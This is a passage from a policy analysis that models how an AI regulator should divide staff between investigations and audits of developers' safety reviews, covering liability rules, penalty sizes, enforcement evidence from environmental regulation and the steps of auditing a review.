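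In the model, these pressures work like a higher cost for a genuine review. A developer that fixes every problem it finds has little to fear from its records, but it can't know before the review whether it will be able to fix them all.

### Negligence and safe harbours

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A safe harbour rule states in advance what a company must do to avoid liability, such as obtain a certificate for its safety review. If courts and regulators accept any review on file as proof of care, the credit is full (m = 1) and the baseline applies.

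Ordinary negligence law usually gives less protection than this. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts typically regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A company may also have to show that it followed its industry's common safety standards.

If investigators and courts could tell a sham review from a genuine one without extra work, every investigation would catch developers that faked a review as well as those that filed none. The regulator could put all its staff on investigations and reach a threshold of $2 million, as under strict liability, while careful developers paid nothing for honest mistakes. But courts may not be able to tell the difference. According to Krawiec, companies can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective compliance system, and judges and regulators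 find it hard to determine whether one works, especially after the event.

Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence, by contrast, can make people search too hard for information, because someone who learns what due care requires and meets that standard escapes liability altogether. Shavell found that the effect depends on the details of the rule, including whether the duty covers the decision to become informed or only the precautions taken afterward. A duty to test gives an AI developer a direct reason to search, while a duty to install reasonable safeguards may not require it to.

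Arlen and Kraakman favour a duty as the way to make companies monitor themselves. If the fine in their earlier example is set at twice the cost of monitoring, a company that does not monitor expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor, it escapes liability for its employees' offences and pays only for the monitoring. Monitoring costs half as much as the fine, so the company monitors.

They add that a duty makes a company's promises to its own staff more believable. Managers may promise to investigate and report offences, but doing so is costly, and once an offence has occurred they may prefer to let the matter drop. A penalty for failing to act gives them a reason to keep the promise. AI developers have a similar problem with promises to delay a model if it fails a safety test, because the delay is most expensive when a rival is about to release its own model.

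Arlen and Kraakman still want to keep some strict liability. A company that escapes liability by taking care has no reason to consider the harm that still occurs, so it does too much of the dangerous activity. The lawyer Gabriel Weil applies this argument to AI, saying that negligence cases are about precautions and that courts will find no fault if a model does something nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as the careless act, as they have done with drugs too harmful for anyone to use. In every case he found, the developer defended itself by saying it had taken reasonable precautions, not that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

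Ramakrishnan argues for negligence partly because developers can go bankrupt. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and so of surviving. The argument is strong for disasters on this scale, but it holds only if a developer whose model had just done $1 trillion of damage might still convince a jury.

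### Partial credit

A legislature can also let a review on file remove part of the no-review penalty. Investigators then recover the remaining share, 1 − m, from a developer with a sham on file, even if they never discover that the review is false. The expected cost of a sham becomes

s + q (1 − m) F_n + a F_s

The regulator should do no audits at all unless two conditions hold. The first is that shams are worth buying when everyone is on investigations:

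m (B / k_q) F_n > s

The left side is the expected penalty that the credit removes. In the example, this is $2 million times the credit, m. A sham review costs $1 million, so developers have no reason to fake one until m exceeds one half.

The second condition is that audits raise the cost of a sham by more than investigations would, per unit of effort:

F_s / k_a > (1 − m) F_n / k_q

With equal penalties and three-quarters credit, this condition holds unless an audit takes more than four times as much effort as an investigation. If it fails, the regulator should rely on investigations, not audits, to catch sham reviews, even though faking a review costs a developer less than skipping one.

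When both conditions hold, the regulator again sets the cost of skipping equal to the cost of faking, which gives

q = (B F_s + k_a s) / (k_q F_s + m k_a F_n)

a = (m B F_n − k_q s) / (k_q F_s + m k_a F_n)

The last column of the table shows what happens if genuine reviews miss one hazard in five and careful developers get the same credit when investigators find one of those hazards.

| Review credit | Investigation rate | Audit rate | Share of effort on audits | Threshold | Threshold if genuine reviews miss one hazard in five |
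|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | 20% | 0% | 0% | $2m | $1.6m |
| Half | 20% | 0% | 0% | $2m | $1.8m |
| Three-quarters | 18.7% | 4% | 6.7% | $1.87m | $1.77m |
| Full (baseline) | 17.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | $1.75m | $1.75m |

Half credit deters exactly as much as no credit if reviews are perfect. When reviews are imperfect, half credit is the best rule in the table because it protects careful developers from some of the consequences of honest misses without making sham reviews worthwhile.

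How much credit the law can give for safety reviews before audits are needed depends on the cost of a sham review and the size of the regulator. If the regulator had twelve staff instead of six, developers would start to fake reviews once the credit passed one quarter, because investigators would catch more developers and protection would be worth more. If AI cut the cost of a sham review to zero, any credit would require audits. With half credit, the six-person regulator would then need to put about 14 per cent of its effort into audits, and the threshold with perfect reviews would be $1.71 million.

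Arlen and Kraakman reached a similar recommendation for different reasons. For most kinds of misconduct, they prefer a "composite regime", which sets a high penalty and reduces it for companies that monitor their staff and report offences. A company that does everything required still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection. The reduction gives the company a reason to monitor, and the remaining penalty makes it bear the full cost of its activities. They thought the composite rules then in force in the United States had the right general form but gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

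There is some evidence from pollution regulation that the amount of credit matters. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states offered legal protection to companies that audited themselves and reported violations. Limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, while more sweeping immunity increased it by weakening companies' reasons to prevent pollution. The direction of these effects is consistent with the table, but their size may not carry over to AI, where hazards are much harder to measure than emissions.

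### The argument over safe harbours

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy writer Dean Ball proposes a safe harbour for developers of advanced models. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models.

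The theory of information-gathering supports this kind of bargain. A developer that fears its own test results has less to fear if testing also earns it protection. With a certificate, it can know in advance what is expected, while in a negligence case it may have to guess what a jury will think years later. Private certifiers could also do some of the regulator's work. If they alone exposed one sham in ten, and each exposed developer paid the full sham penalty, a sham would cost a developer $2 million on average in the running example. The regulator could then put all six of its people on investigations and reach a threshold of $2 million, even with full credit. But developers would choose their certifiers, and a certifier that wanted their business might prefer not to expose shams, in which case the regulator would have to audit the certifiers.

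Krawiec objects that such bargains reward paperwork. If a company can copy the signs of good compliance, it can keep a profitable but illegal practice and still reduce its liability. Its customers and investors may also trust it more. Managers may prefer a cosmetic system because they often gain from misconduct and bear few of the losses.

The running example supports her objection if nobody checks the reviews. With all six staff on investigations, the threshold in the baseline was only $1 million, half of what it would be with no credit. Audits reverse most of that reduction in the baseline, and a limit on the credit can prevent it. Her objection is therefore strongest against safe harbours that give full protection without any audits of the reviews.

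Krawiec also argues that credit makes honest companies waste money. Any large organisation will have a violation sooner or later, so when the law treats companies without elaborate compliance systems harshly, even a company committed to obeying the law has to buy the expected documents and training. This objection applies even if audits are good. In the baseline, a developer whose genuine review costs $1.5 million does the review. If the safe harbour also required $300,000 of paperwork that made nothing safer, the total cost would be $1.8 million and complying would no longer be worthwhile for the developer. Lawmakers can limit this waste by tying the credit to tests and decisions that a genuine review would include anyway.

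Van der Merwe and colleagues give another reason for caution. They accept that a legislature may decide to let compliance with regulations protect developers from lawsuits, but they warn that rules can fall behind a fast-moving technology and that companies will know more about it than the regulator. Courts judge each case after the harm has occurred and can expect more of a developer than the regulations did. A developer with full protection would have no legal reason to go beyond the certified standard, even if it learned of a danger that the standard did not cover.

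Some people who support giving companies credit in sentencing or settlement do not support a complete defence. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that Arlen opposes letting companies escape criminal liability by pointing to a compliance programme. She does support deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold back charges in return for commitments from the company.

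### Liability only for known hazards

A rule that punishes a company only if it knew about a hazard is the worst rule considered here for a safety regulator. A developer that never tests its model does not know what is wrong with it, so it faces no penalty if it is investigated. The no-review penalty is therefore effectively zero, and so is the threshold, however the regulator divides its staff. Testing exposes a developer to a risk it could have avoided, because it must then fix what it finds or face the penalty.

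Courts can close part of this gap by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. A company is wilfully blind if it suspects a hazard and deliberately avoids confirming it. Suppose courts find that 30 per cent of the developers caught without a review were wilfully blind. The average penalty for having no review is then $3 million instead of $10 million. With all six staff on investigations, the threshold is 0.2 × $3 million = $600,000. A sham review costs $1 million, so no developer would buy one to avoid that expected loss. Audits therefore have no use, and all six staff should work on investigations.

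This changes if courts become stricter. At 50 per cent, the expected loss from staying ignorant reaches $1 million, the price of a sham. Beyond that point, a developer may want a shallow test on file so that it can say it looked and found nothing. If such a test fully protects the developer unless an auditor exposes it, the regulator needs auditors. At 80 per cent, for example, audits should take about 8 per cent of the regulator's effort, and the threshold is $1.47 million. Wilful blindness is also hard to prove against a developer with a shallow test, because the court has to decide whether the developer missed the hazard on purpose or through poor testing.

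Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed a rule called "inverse negligence", which is nearly the reverse of a knowledge rule. The authorities would impose an extra fine for a hazard that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. Companies that look for hazards fix these, so only companies that did not look pay the extra fine. The fine can therefore be large enough to make looking worthwhile without distorting what companies do about the hazards they find. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes a company more severely if it knew. To apply inverse negligence, the authorities need to know roughly what it costs to fix hazards of different sizes, but not what a company knew. Perhaps nobody outside the leading developers could estimate that cost for a new kind of AI hazard.

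Ramakrishnan suggests several simpler ways to penalize developers for ignorance of their risks. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent experts to look for risks of that kind. Directors who had not employed such experts could be personally liable after a catastrophe. These measures would still take effect only after someone had been hurt and won a case. Ramakrishnan doubts that any form of liability can fully overcome developers' reasons not to look for risks. He concludes that the law should require them to investigate their risks in advance and empower independent parties to check that they do so properly.

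### A filing duty

A filing duty takes the regulator part of the way there. Because developers must file their reviews, the regulator can see which are missing without an investigation. Suppose the regulator can also impose the $10 million penalty with negligible effort. Skipping a review then costs a developer $10 million for certain, and all six staff are free to audit. The audit rate is 60 per cent and the expected cost of a sham is

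$1 million + 0.6 × $10 million = $7 million

The threshold is therefore $7 million, four times the baseline figure. Without any auditors, it would be only $1 million, because a developer could meet the duty with a sham review. A single auditor would raise it to $2 million, a level that takes six investigators to reach under strict liability.

The duty needs a serious penalty. If a developer lost only $3 million for filing nothing, the threshold could not rise above $3 million, and two auditors would be enough to reach it.

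The filing duty also works only for developers that the regulator knows about. Some may deny that the duty applies to them or keep a model hidden, like the "ghosts" in Erard and Ho's model of income tax, who file no return. If hiding cost nothing and the only risk were an investigation, the regulator would be back in the baseline, with a threshold of $1.75 million. If hiding cost a developer $3 million in lost business, the regulator would do best with an even split. Three investigators would raise the total expected cost of hiding to $4 million, and three auditors would raise the cost of a sham to the same amount, which would be the threshold. A filing duty therefore justifies moving everyone to audits only if developers find it very hard to stay off the register.

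Filings may also be misleading. Pfaff and Sanchirico considered a rule that lowers the fine for companies that disclose their own violations. If disclosures are always truthful, the rule gives companies the right incentives to look for harm and fix it. If they are not, a company may admit to lesser violations in the hope that the authorities will stop looking for serious ones. It may even invent a moderate violation without having looked at all. An AI developer could likewise report a few modest weaknesses and leave out a test that went badly. An auditor who checked only the reported results would find nothing wrong, so audits under a filing duty also have to look for tests that the developer ran but did not report.

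## How the size of the penalties changes the split

Most of the examples so far set both the no-review penalty and the sham penalty at $10 million. A legislature can set them separately, and each one affects how the regulator should divide its staff. The table gives the best split for the six-person regulator under the baseline rule, where a sham costs $1 million and an investigation takes three times the effort of an audit.

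| No-review penalty | Sham penalty | Investigation rate | Audit rate | Share of effort on audits | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $10m | 17.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | $1.75m |
| $20m | $10m | 14% | 18% | 30% | $2.8m |
| $10m | $20m | 18.6% | 4.3% | 7.1% | $1.86m |
| $20m | $20m | 16.25% | 11.25% | 18.75% | $3.25m |

A heavier penalty for one offence lets the regulator move staff to deal with the other. If the penalty for skipping a review doubles, each investigator deters twice as much, so the regulator needs fewer investigators and can move some to audits. Doubling the penalty for faking a review likewise lets it move some auditors to investigations.

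Doubling the no-review penalty raises the threshold much more than doubling the sham penalty, because investigations take up most of the staff. In the original example, it takes three investigators to raise the expected cost of skipping a review by $1 million, and one auditor to do the same for a sham review. Doubling the no-review penalty cuts the three investigators to one and a half, who are enough for the first $1 million of the threshold. Each further million also needs an auditor, so it takes two and a half people. The regulator has four and a half people left after the first million, enough to raise the threshold by another $1.8 million. Doubling the sham penalty saves nothing on the first million and only half an auditor on each further million.

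When the penalties are equal, the first extra dollar of no-review penalty raises the threshold seven times as much as the first extra dollar of sham penalty. The best split has the same seven-to-one ratio of investigators to auditors. Raising the no-review penalty alone, however high, keeps the threshold below $7 million, the level six auditors could reach if skipping were impossible, while the limit for the sham penalty alone is $2 million, the level six investigators could reach if faking were impossible.

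Doubling both penalties has the same effect as doubling the staff. The last row of the table matches the result for a twelve-person regulator with $10 million penalties.

The regulator has to move its staff to get the full benefit of larger penalties. If only one penalty doubled and the regulator kept the original split, the other offence would still cost a developer $1.75 million and the threshold would not change. If both penalties doubled, the original split would give a threshold of $2.5 million instead of $3.25 million.

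### Making a sham cost more than no review

A legislature that considers a sham safety review worse than skipping the review may want to penalise it more heavily, so that developers it cannot deter file nothing rather than a false review. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that this can conflict with deterring offences in general, because the penalty for the lesser offence may have to be so low that too many people commit it.

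The six-person regulator faces a similar trade-off. Suppose it wants a sham to cost developers $500,000 more than skipping. With both penalties at $10 million, it has to move some investigators to audits, and the threshold falls from $1.75 million to about $1.63 million. With a sham penalty of $20 million, it can get the same gap with a threshold of about $1.79 million. This is perhaps the best reason to raise the sham penalty, since the increase does little for the threshold by itself.

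The split also depends on when a developer decides to fake a review. The baseline assumes that it decides before it knows whether investigators will come. A developer that is otherwise certain to pay a $10 million penalty has much more to gain from producing a backdated review. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a comparable case, in which an offender who has been caught pretends to be too poor to pay the fine. In that case, the best penalty for the lie is the original fine divided by the probability of an audit, because the harm from the lie is the unpaid fine.

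At the baseline audit rate of 7.5 per cent, the sham penalty would have to be $120 million to deter a backdated review that costs $1 million to produce. It is easier to audit reviews that first appear after an investigation has begun much more often, because there should be few of them. If the regulator audits at least nine in ten of these, a $10 million penalty is enough.

### When the largest fine is too small

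An expected penalty cannot exceed the penalty itself. If a genuine review costs $20 million and the largest fine is $1 million, a developer saves money by skipping the review however the regulator divides its staff, even if an investigation is certain. With both penalties at $1 million, the six-person regulator should put everyone on investigations, and the threshold is only $200,000.

To deter a developer with a $20 million review, the same six people would need penalties of about $132 million for each offence. With penalties of $20 million, the regulator would need about 40 people, enough to investigate every developer without a review and audit 95 per cent of the reviews on file. (A later section compares the maximum fines in the AI laws now in force.)

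A cap on fines does not necessarily cap the total penalty, because a developer that is caught may lose more than the fine. If a model earns $3 million a week, an order to withdraw it for ten weeks costs the developer $30 million. A $1 million fine brings the total to $31 million, and if this penalty applies to both offences, the threshold rises to $4.9 million.

An order to carry out the missing review deters nothing by itself, because a developer that risks only the order can wait to see whether the regulator catches it and pay for the review then. Added to the $10 million penalties in the running example, the order raises the threshold from $1.75 million to about $2.06 million. The spending that such orders require can overstate how much they deter. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions in fiscal year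 2011 led to $168 million in fines and about $19 billion in required spending on pollution control, but much of the $19 billion was probably money that the companies should have spent anyway.

Daily fines have a similar weakness if they start when the regulator gives its order, because a developer can avoid them by complying promptly. They are more useful if they run from the day the developer released the model. At $100,000 a day, a developer that the regulator catches after a year would owe $36.5 million.

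Customers and investors can add to the legal penalty on their own. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review written for the Environmental Protection Agency, cites research linking poor environmental performance to lower company values. An AI developer could likewise lose contracts after an enforcement case. It would probably lose more for a sham safety review than for a missing one, because customers may have relied on the sham review. The total penalty for a sham review would then be larger even if the legal penalties were equal, so the regulator should do somewhat fewer audits.

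Personal liability is another option, but Polinsky and Shavell note that fining an employee often makes no difference, because the company can agree to cover the fine. If the company does not cover it and the employee cannot pay, deterrence is weaker than if the company had been fined. The threat of prison can add deterrence, because a company can punish its staff only by cutting their pay or dismissing them, which may be too little to stop someone who gains a lot from an offence. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date might be in that position. Shimshack describes a study of US companies from 1970 to 1997 in which criminal sanctions seemed to reduce repeat offences more than civil or administrative penalties, but calls its results extremely preliminary.

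### When a developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover what it might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the problems that could weaken AI developers' incentives to take care. A start-up with $4 million in assets treats a $10 million fine as a $4 million one. At the baseline split, skipping a review costs it $700,000 on average, so it will not pay for a genuine $1 million review. Raising the fine to $20 million does not change that decision.

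Large developers have the same problem with very large disasters. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more harm than the whole industry could pay for. US law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but the paper points out that this does not limit the harm itself.

A regulator can avoid this problem by punishing the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If detection is certain, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters the company as much as a $10 million fine for a spill, and the company is more likely to be able to pay it.

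A penalty for releasing a model without a review works like the fine for using the tank. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage, making the expected harm $100 million. A developer with $5 billion in assets can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected liability is only $5 million. If the regulator investigates 17.5 per cent of developers without a review, a penalty of about $570 million would give a developer that skips the review an expected penalty of about $100 million, equal to the expected harm. The developer could afford the $570 million. The right penalty is hard to choose, though, because nobody knows the chance of a disaster nearly as precisely as the chance that a tank will rupture.

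Insurance could also help, because an insurer may have more money than the developer and has a reason to check how careful the developer is. But insured companies have less to lose, so they may take less care. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers could reduce the net risk of catastrophic accidents, but only if governments require the right kind of cover. He favours a specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it insures.

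### High fines and rare detection

If higher penalties can replace enforcement effort, the cheapest policy seems to be very high fines and very few inspectors. When both penalties are $10 million, six people are enough to reach the $1.75 million threshold. At $20 million, three people could reach it, and at $100 million, one person working slightly more than half-time could.

Polinsky and Shavell trace this argument to Becker. Fines cost society little because they only transfer money, while inspections use up inspectors' time. If a fine is less than the offender's total wealth, the government can raise it, cut the detection rate in proportion, and save money without reducing deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell think many governments could use the argument more than they do. In 1995, for instance, the US tax authority audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns and usually charged a penalty of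 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, so someone who evaded a dollar of tax could expect to pay about two cents.

They do not recommend combining enormous fines with rare detection, partly because people dislike risk. Under that policy, a few unlucky offenders lose everything and the rest pay nothing. A lower fine with a higher detection rate can deter the same people while imposing less risk, which may justify the cost of more inspectors.

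This objection applies less clearly to safety reviews. A duty to do a genuine review punishes only developers who fail to meet that standard, so those who comply bear no risk. Under this kind of rule, the highest possible fine is again the best in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model. Large companies are also usually less averse to risk than individuals, although their managers may not be.

The objection applies again if the regulator can make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly call 5 per cent of genuine reviews shams. At the baseline split, a careful developer faces an expected loss of 0.075 × 0.05 × $10 million = $37,500. If penalties are ten times as high and the regulator has a tenth of the staff, the expected loss is the same, but the developer is a tenth as likely to be penalised and would lose $100 million if it were. A large developer might not care about the difference, but a loss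 of that size could ruin a small one that did nothing wrong.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that the expected penalty has to be multiplied by 1 minus the rate of wrongful acquittals and minus the rate of wrongful convictions. If inspectors clear 20 per cent of the guilty and find against 5 per cent of the innocent, a quarter of the deterrent effect disappears. Wrongful convictions reduce it because they make obeying the law more expensive, and so reduce the advantage of obeying it. (How often audits go wrong is a question for a later section.)

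People also care whether a punishment fits the offence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example of double parking, the government wants an expected fine of $10, and each driver owns $10,000. The cheapest policy is to fine one offender in a thousand everything they own, which most people would find outrageous. If people will accept a fine of no more than $100, the government has to catch one offender in ten. The same reasoning would limit the fine for a developer that skipped a review of a model that turned out to be harmless. Fairness is harder to judge when the offender is a company, because shareholders and customers who did nothing wrong may bear much of the cost.

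Very high fines may not work as planned. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that juries may convict less often when the punishment is severe, and that offenders may try harder to avoid detection. If doubling a fine makes courts half as likely to impose it, the expected penalty doesn't change. A developer facing a very high penalty for sham reviews might also spend more on making its sham convincing. This would make faking more expensive, which helps, but auditors would miss more shams.

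### How much auditing is too much

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found that, in their model of audited applicants, welfare peaks at an intermediate audit rate when audits sometimes flag honest applicants by mistake.

Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to an applicant, a fake costs 1, and an applicant flagged by an audit loses 90 in total, including the acceptance. An audit rate of 10 per cent is then enough to make faking pointless. If an audit is one-fifth as likely to flag an honest applicant as a fake one, 2 per cent of honest applicants are wrongly flagged at that rate. More audits would deter no further faking and only increase the number of false accusations. Above a rate of about 56 per cent, honest applicants stop applying.

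The peak is this sharp because everyone who might fake has the same amount to gain. AI developers' review costs differ, so raising the audit rate can continue to deter more of them, provided the regulator also investigates enough to stop them from skipping reviews. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulation with more varied applicants still produced a peak. The best audit rate for the organisation was higher than the best rate overall, because the organisation did not bear the harm of false accusations.

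The same indifference affects the choice between harsher penalties and more frequent audits. In the example, a loss of 180 and an audit rate of 5 per cent would deter as well as a loss of 90 and a rate of 10 per cent. Half as many honest applicants would be flagged, but each would lose twice as much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. If it grows with the square of the penalty, each false accusation does four times as much harm and the total harm doubles. An enforcer that considers the expense of audits but not this harm will choose the most severe penalty allowed and do as few audits as it can, whereas a planner who counts the harm will choose a lower penalty and more audits.

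In the paper's main example, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much people gain by faking. If faking becomes more profitable, as it would if automation made sham safety reviews cheaper for developers, the planner should raise the audit rate and keep the penalty the same.

A regulator with a fixed staff has little reason to prefer severe penalties, because it saves nothing by auditing less. The legislature has more reason to prefer them, since it can raise fines for free but has to pay for new staff. Compensating developers that win an appeal would make the government bear some of the cost of false accusations, and might lead it to choose a better balance between fines and staffing.

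### Do companies respond to expected penalties?

All these calculations assume that developers weigh the penalty by its probability. The best evidence on whether companies do this comes from environmental regulation. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed research on pollution rules, mostly in the US, and found that inspections and sanctions consistently reduced later violations, both at the companies targeted and at others. They also reduced emissions, which suggests that companies were changing more than their paperwork.

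One study in Shimshack's earlier review examined 217 pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined. Larger fines had larger effects, while notices of violation without a fine had little effect. The effect of a fine fell to about 27 per cent in the second year, so a regulator that wants to keep its reputation has to keep bringing cases.

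The evidence that companies respond to the size of a possible fine is weaker. When the maximum penalties for hazardous waste violations rose ten- to twentyfold, the probability of a violation at 8,411 facilities fell by only about 15 per cent. In the baseline, multiplying both penalties by ten would raise the threshold from $1.75 million to $15.25 million. The probability of a violation and the threshold measure different things, and the fines imposed may have risen much less than the maximum. Still, if companies simply multiplied the legal maximum by the probability of detection, violations should have fallen further.

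Surveys suggest why it did not. In one survey of 233 firms in eight industries, 89 per cent of respondents could recall an enforcement action against another company, and 63 per cent had taken some environmental action after hearing about one. Many knew what the violation was but could not remember the size of the penalty. Related interviews suggested that a fine against another company worked mainly as a reminder to pay attention to the rules, or as reassurance that competitors also had to obey them.

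Other studies fit the economic theory better. At 249 power plants, the threat of a lawsuit reduced emissions but actual lawsuits had little further effect, as one would expect if companies look ahead. Plants owned by larger companies responded less to inspections than plants owned by smaller ones, but more to enforcement actions such as penalties. This may be encouraging for an AI regulator, since most leading developers are large or belong to large companies.

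A study of 17 nuclear generators found no deterrent effect from safety sanctions. Each generator already had a resident inspector and more than one further inspection a month, so sanctions may have had little left to change. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey that also covers tax and safety rules, concludes that enforcement has important deterrent effects but that deterrence cannot explain all of companies' environmental behaviour.

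AI developers could respond to penalties more strongly than paper mills do, because there are few of them, they have good lawyers, and they would certainly notice a large fine against a competitor. But they could also respond less, because they may have far more to gain from an early release than a mill has from a little extra pollution.

Read cautiously, this evidence suggests that visible cases matter and that a higher maximum fine may achieve much less than the formulas imply. Suppose a legislature doubles both penalties to $20 million, but developers behave as if the penalties were only $12.5 million. The threshold rises to about $2.13 million instead of $3.25 million, and the regulator should put 15 per cent of its effort into audits instead of 18.75 per cent. Doubling the staff would still raise the threshold to $3.25 million, provided developers noticed the extra investigations and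 audits.

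## How to tell a genuine safety review from a sham

The calculations so far assume that every audit can tell a genuine review from a sham. Real auditors miss some shams and mistake some genuine reviews for shams. How often they err depends on what they check, what the developer lets them see, and who chooses and pays them.

### The steps of an audit

After a regulator picks a review to audit (a later section covers how), its auditors can work through seven steps. Nobody appears to have published a cost for each step, so the table's last column gives rough guesses for one model and one type of hazard, such as help with cyberattacks.

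| Step | Sham it catches | Access it needs | Weeks of one specialist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the tested model is the released one | Tests of a safer or weaker model | Both models or their files, release records | 1 |
| Compare the plan, logs and report | Invented tests, missing bad results | Test plan, raw logs, internal drafts | 3 |
| Check dates against the release decision | Reviews written to justify a decision already made | Document histories, minutes, approvals | 1 |
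| Rerun a sample of tests | Altered scores | The model, the test questions and software, computing power | 5 |
| Judge whether the tests could have found the hazard | Tests the model was bound to pass | A version of the model without safeguards, training tools | 6 |
| Interview staff | Findings that managers kept out of the records | Private conversations with staff the auditor chooses | 3 |
| Check that the developer acted on the findings | Real results that changed nothing | Decision records, the product in use | 2 |

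Developers keep changing a model until its release and sometimes afterwards, so the version they tested may not be the one the public uses. An auditor with access to both versions' files can compare their hashes, which are short codes computed from the files that change if anything in the files does. Without the files, the auditor can ask both versions the same questions and compare the patterns in their answers, which Brundage and colleagues call statistical signatures. The filters and instructions around the model must match too, because they can change its behaviour a great deal. A mismatch doesn't prove that the review was a sham, because a developer may reasonably test a near-final version and then check that the later changes did no harm. But the developer should have a record of that check.

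The auditor then collects the test plan written before testing began, the raw logs and the final report. Every figure in the report should match a run in the logs, and every run in the logs should appear in the report or have a written reason for its absence. A figure may be invented if it has no matching run, and a run left out of the report may have gone badly. A developer could delete the logs of a bad run, but the run would still have used computing time, so the auditor can look for time that no log accounts for.

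The same comparison can reveal a report that softened what the developer knew. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. The private version it gave to METR, a non-profit evaluator, put the central estimate just below a factor of two, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. None of this suggests a sham, but people who read only the public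 version could not know how close the estimate was to two.

Logs can be too long for people to read. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). AI may make reading logs take much less effort, but for now an auditor should check by hand anything that could lead to a penalty.

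Checking dates takes little time. If managers approved a release on Monday and the testers finished the following Friday, the tests had no influence on the decision. A developer can easily backdate one document, but it is harder to make the test logs, staff messages and computing bills all agree with it, so the auditor should compare dates from several systems.

When auditors rerun tests, they should choose the sample themselves and keep the developer from watching, or the developer may learn which tests to prepare for. They must also allow for chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a developer could exploit this allowance by running few attempts. Suppose it reports that a model failed 40 per cent of attempts at a dangerous task. With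 1,000 attempts, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 3 percentage points, so chance would not readily explain an error of 5 points. With 100 attempts, the margin is almost 10 points, and the same error falls within it. The paper proposes a minimum sample size, with auditors flagging any result based on fewer attempts, whatever it shows.

Honest developers can fail this step by chance. An auditor who applies a 95 per cent margin to twenty independent results should expect about one false alarm even if all twenty are accurate. A wider margin makes false alarms rarer, but real misreporting then takes longer to detect.

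### Could the tests have found the hazard?

A developer can run every test exactly as described, keep its records in perfect order, and still produce a sham review by choosing tests that the model was bound to pass. For example, it might ask for help with a cyberattack only in words that the model has learned to refuse, or test the model without the software tools that a real attacker would use.

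An auditor can check a developer's tests by running them on a copy of the model that has had its safeguards removed or been trained to have the dangerous ability. If this copy also passes, the released model's pass is very weak evidence that it is safe. The auditor can also spend a few weeks trying to draw out the hazard with better methods. Success does not prove the review was a sham, because those methods may not have existed when the developer did it. The fair comparison is with what a competent developer could have done at the time, and experts will sometimes disagree about that. Most wrongful findings against careful developers will probably come from this step.

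Interviews help a regulator tell a genuine review from a sham, since staff often know which tests their colleagues considered too easy. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic in autumn 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Interviews are much less useful if managers choose who speaks or sit in the room.

Finally, the auditor lists the serious findings and checks whether each one led to a fix, a delay, or a written reason for accepting the risk. If the developer says it fixed a problem, the auditor tries to reproduce the problem in the current product. A review that produced alarming results but no response is a sham under the definition used here, even if the tests were excellent.

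The guesses in the table add up to 21 weeks. METR's work at Anthropic, which concentrated on a single subject, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. In the running example, if eight developers have reviews on file, each audit takes one and a quarter working years, enough to cover two or three hazards at this rate.

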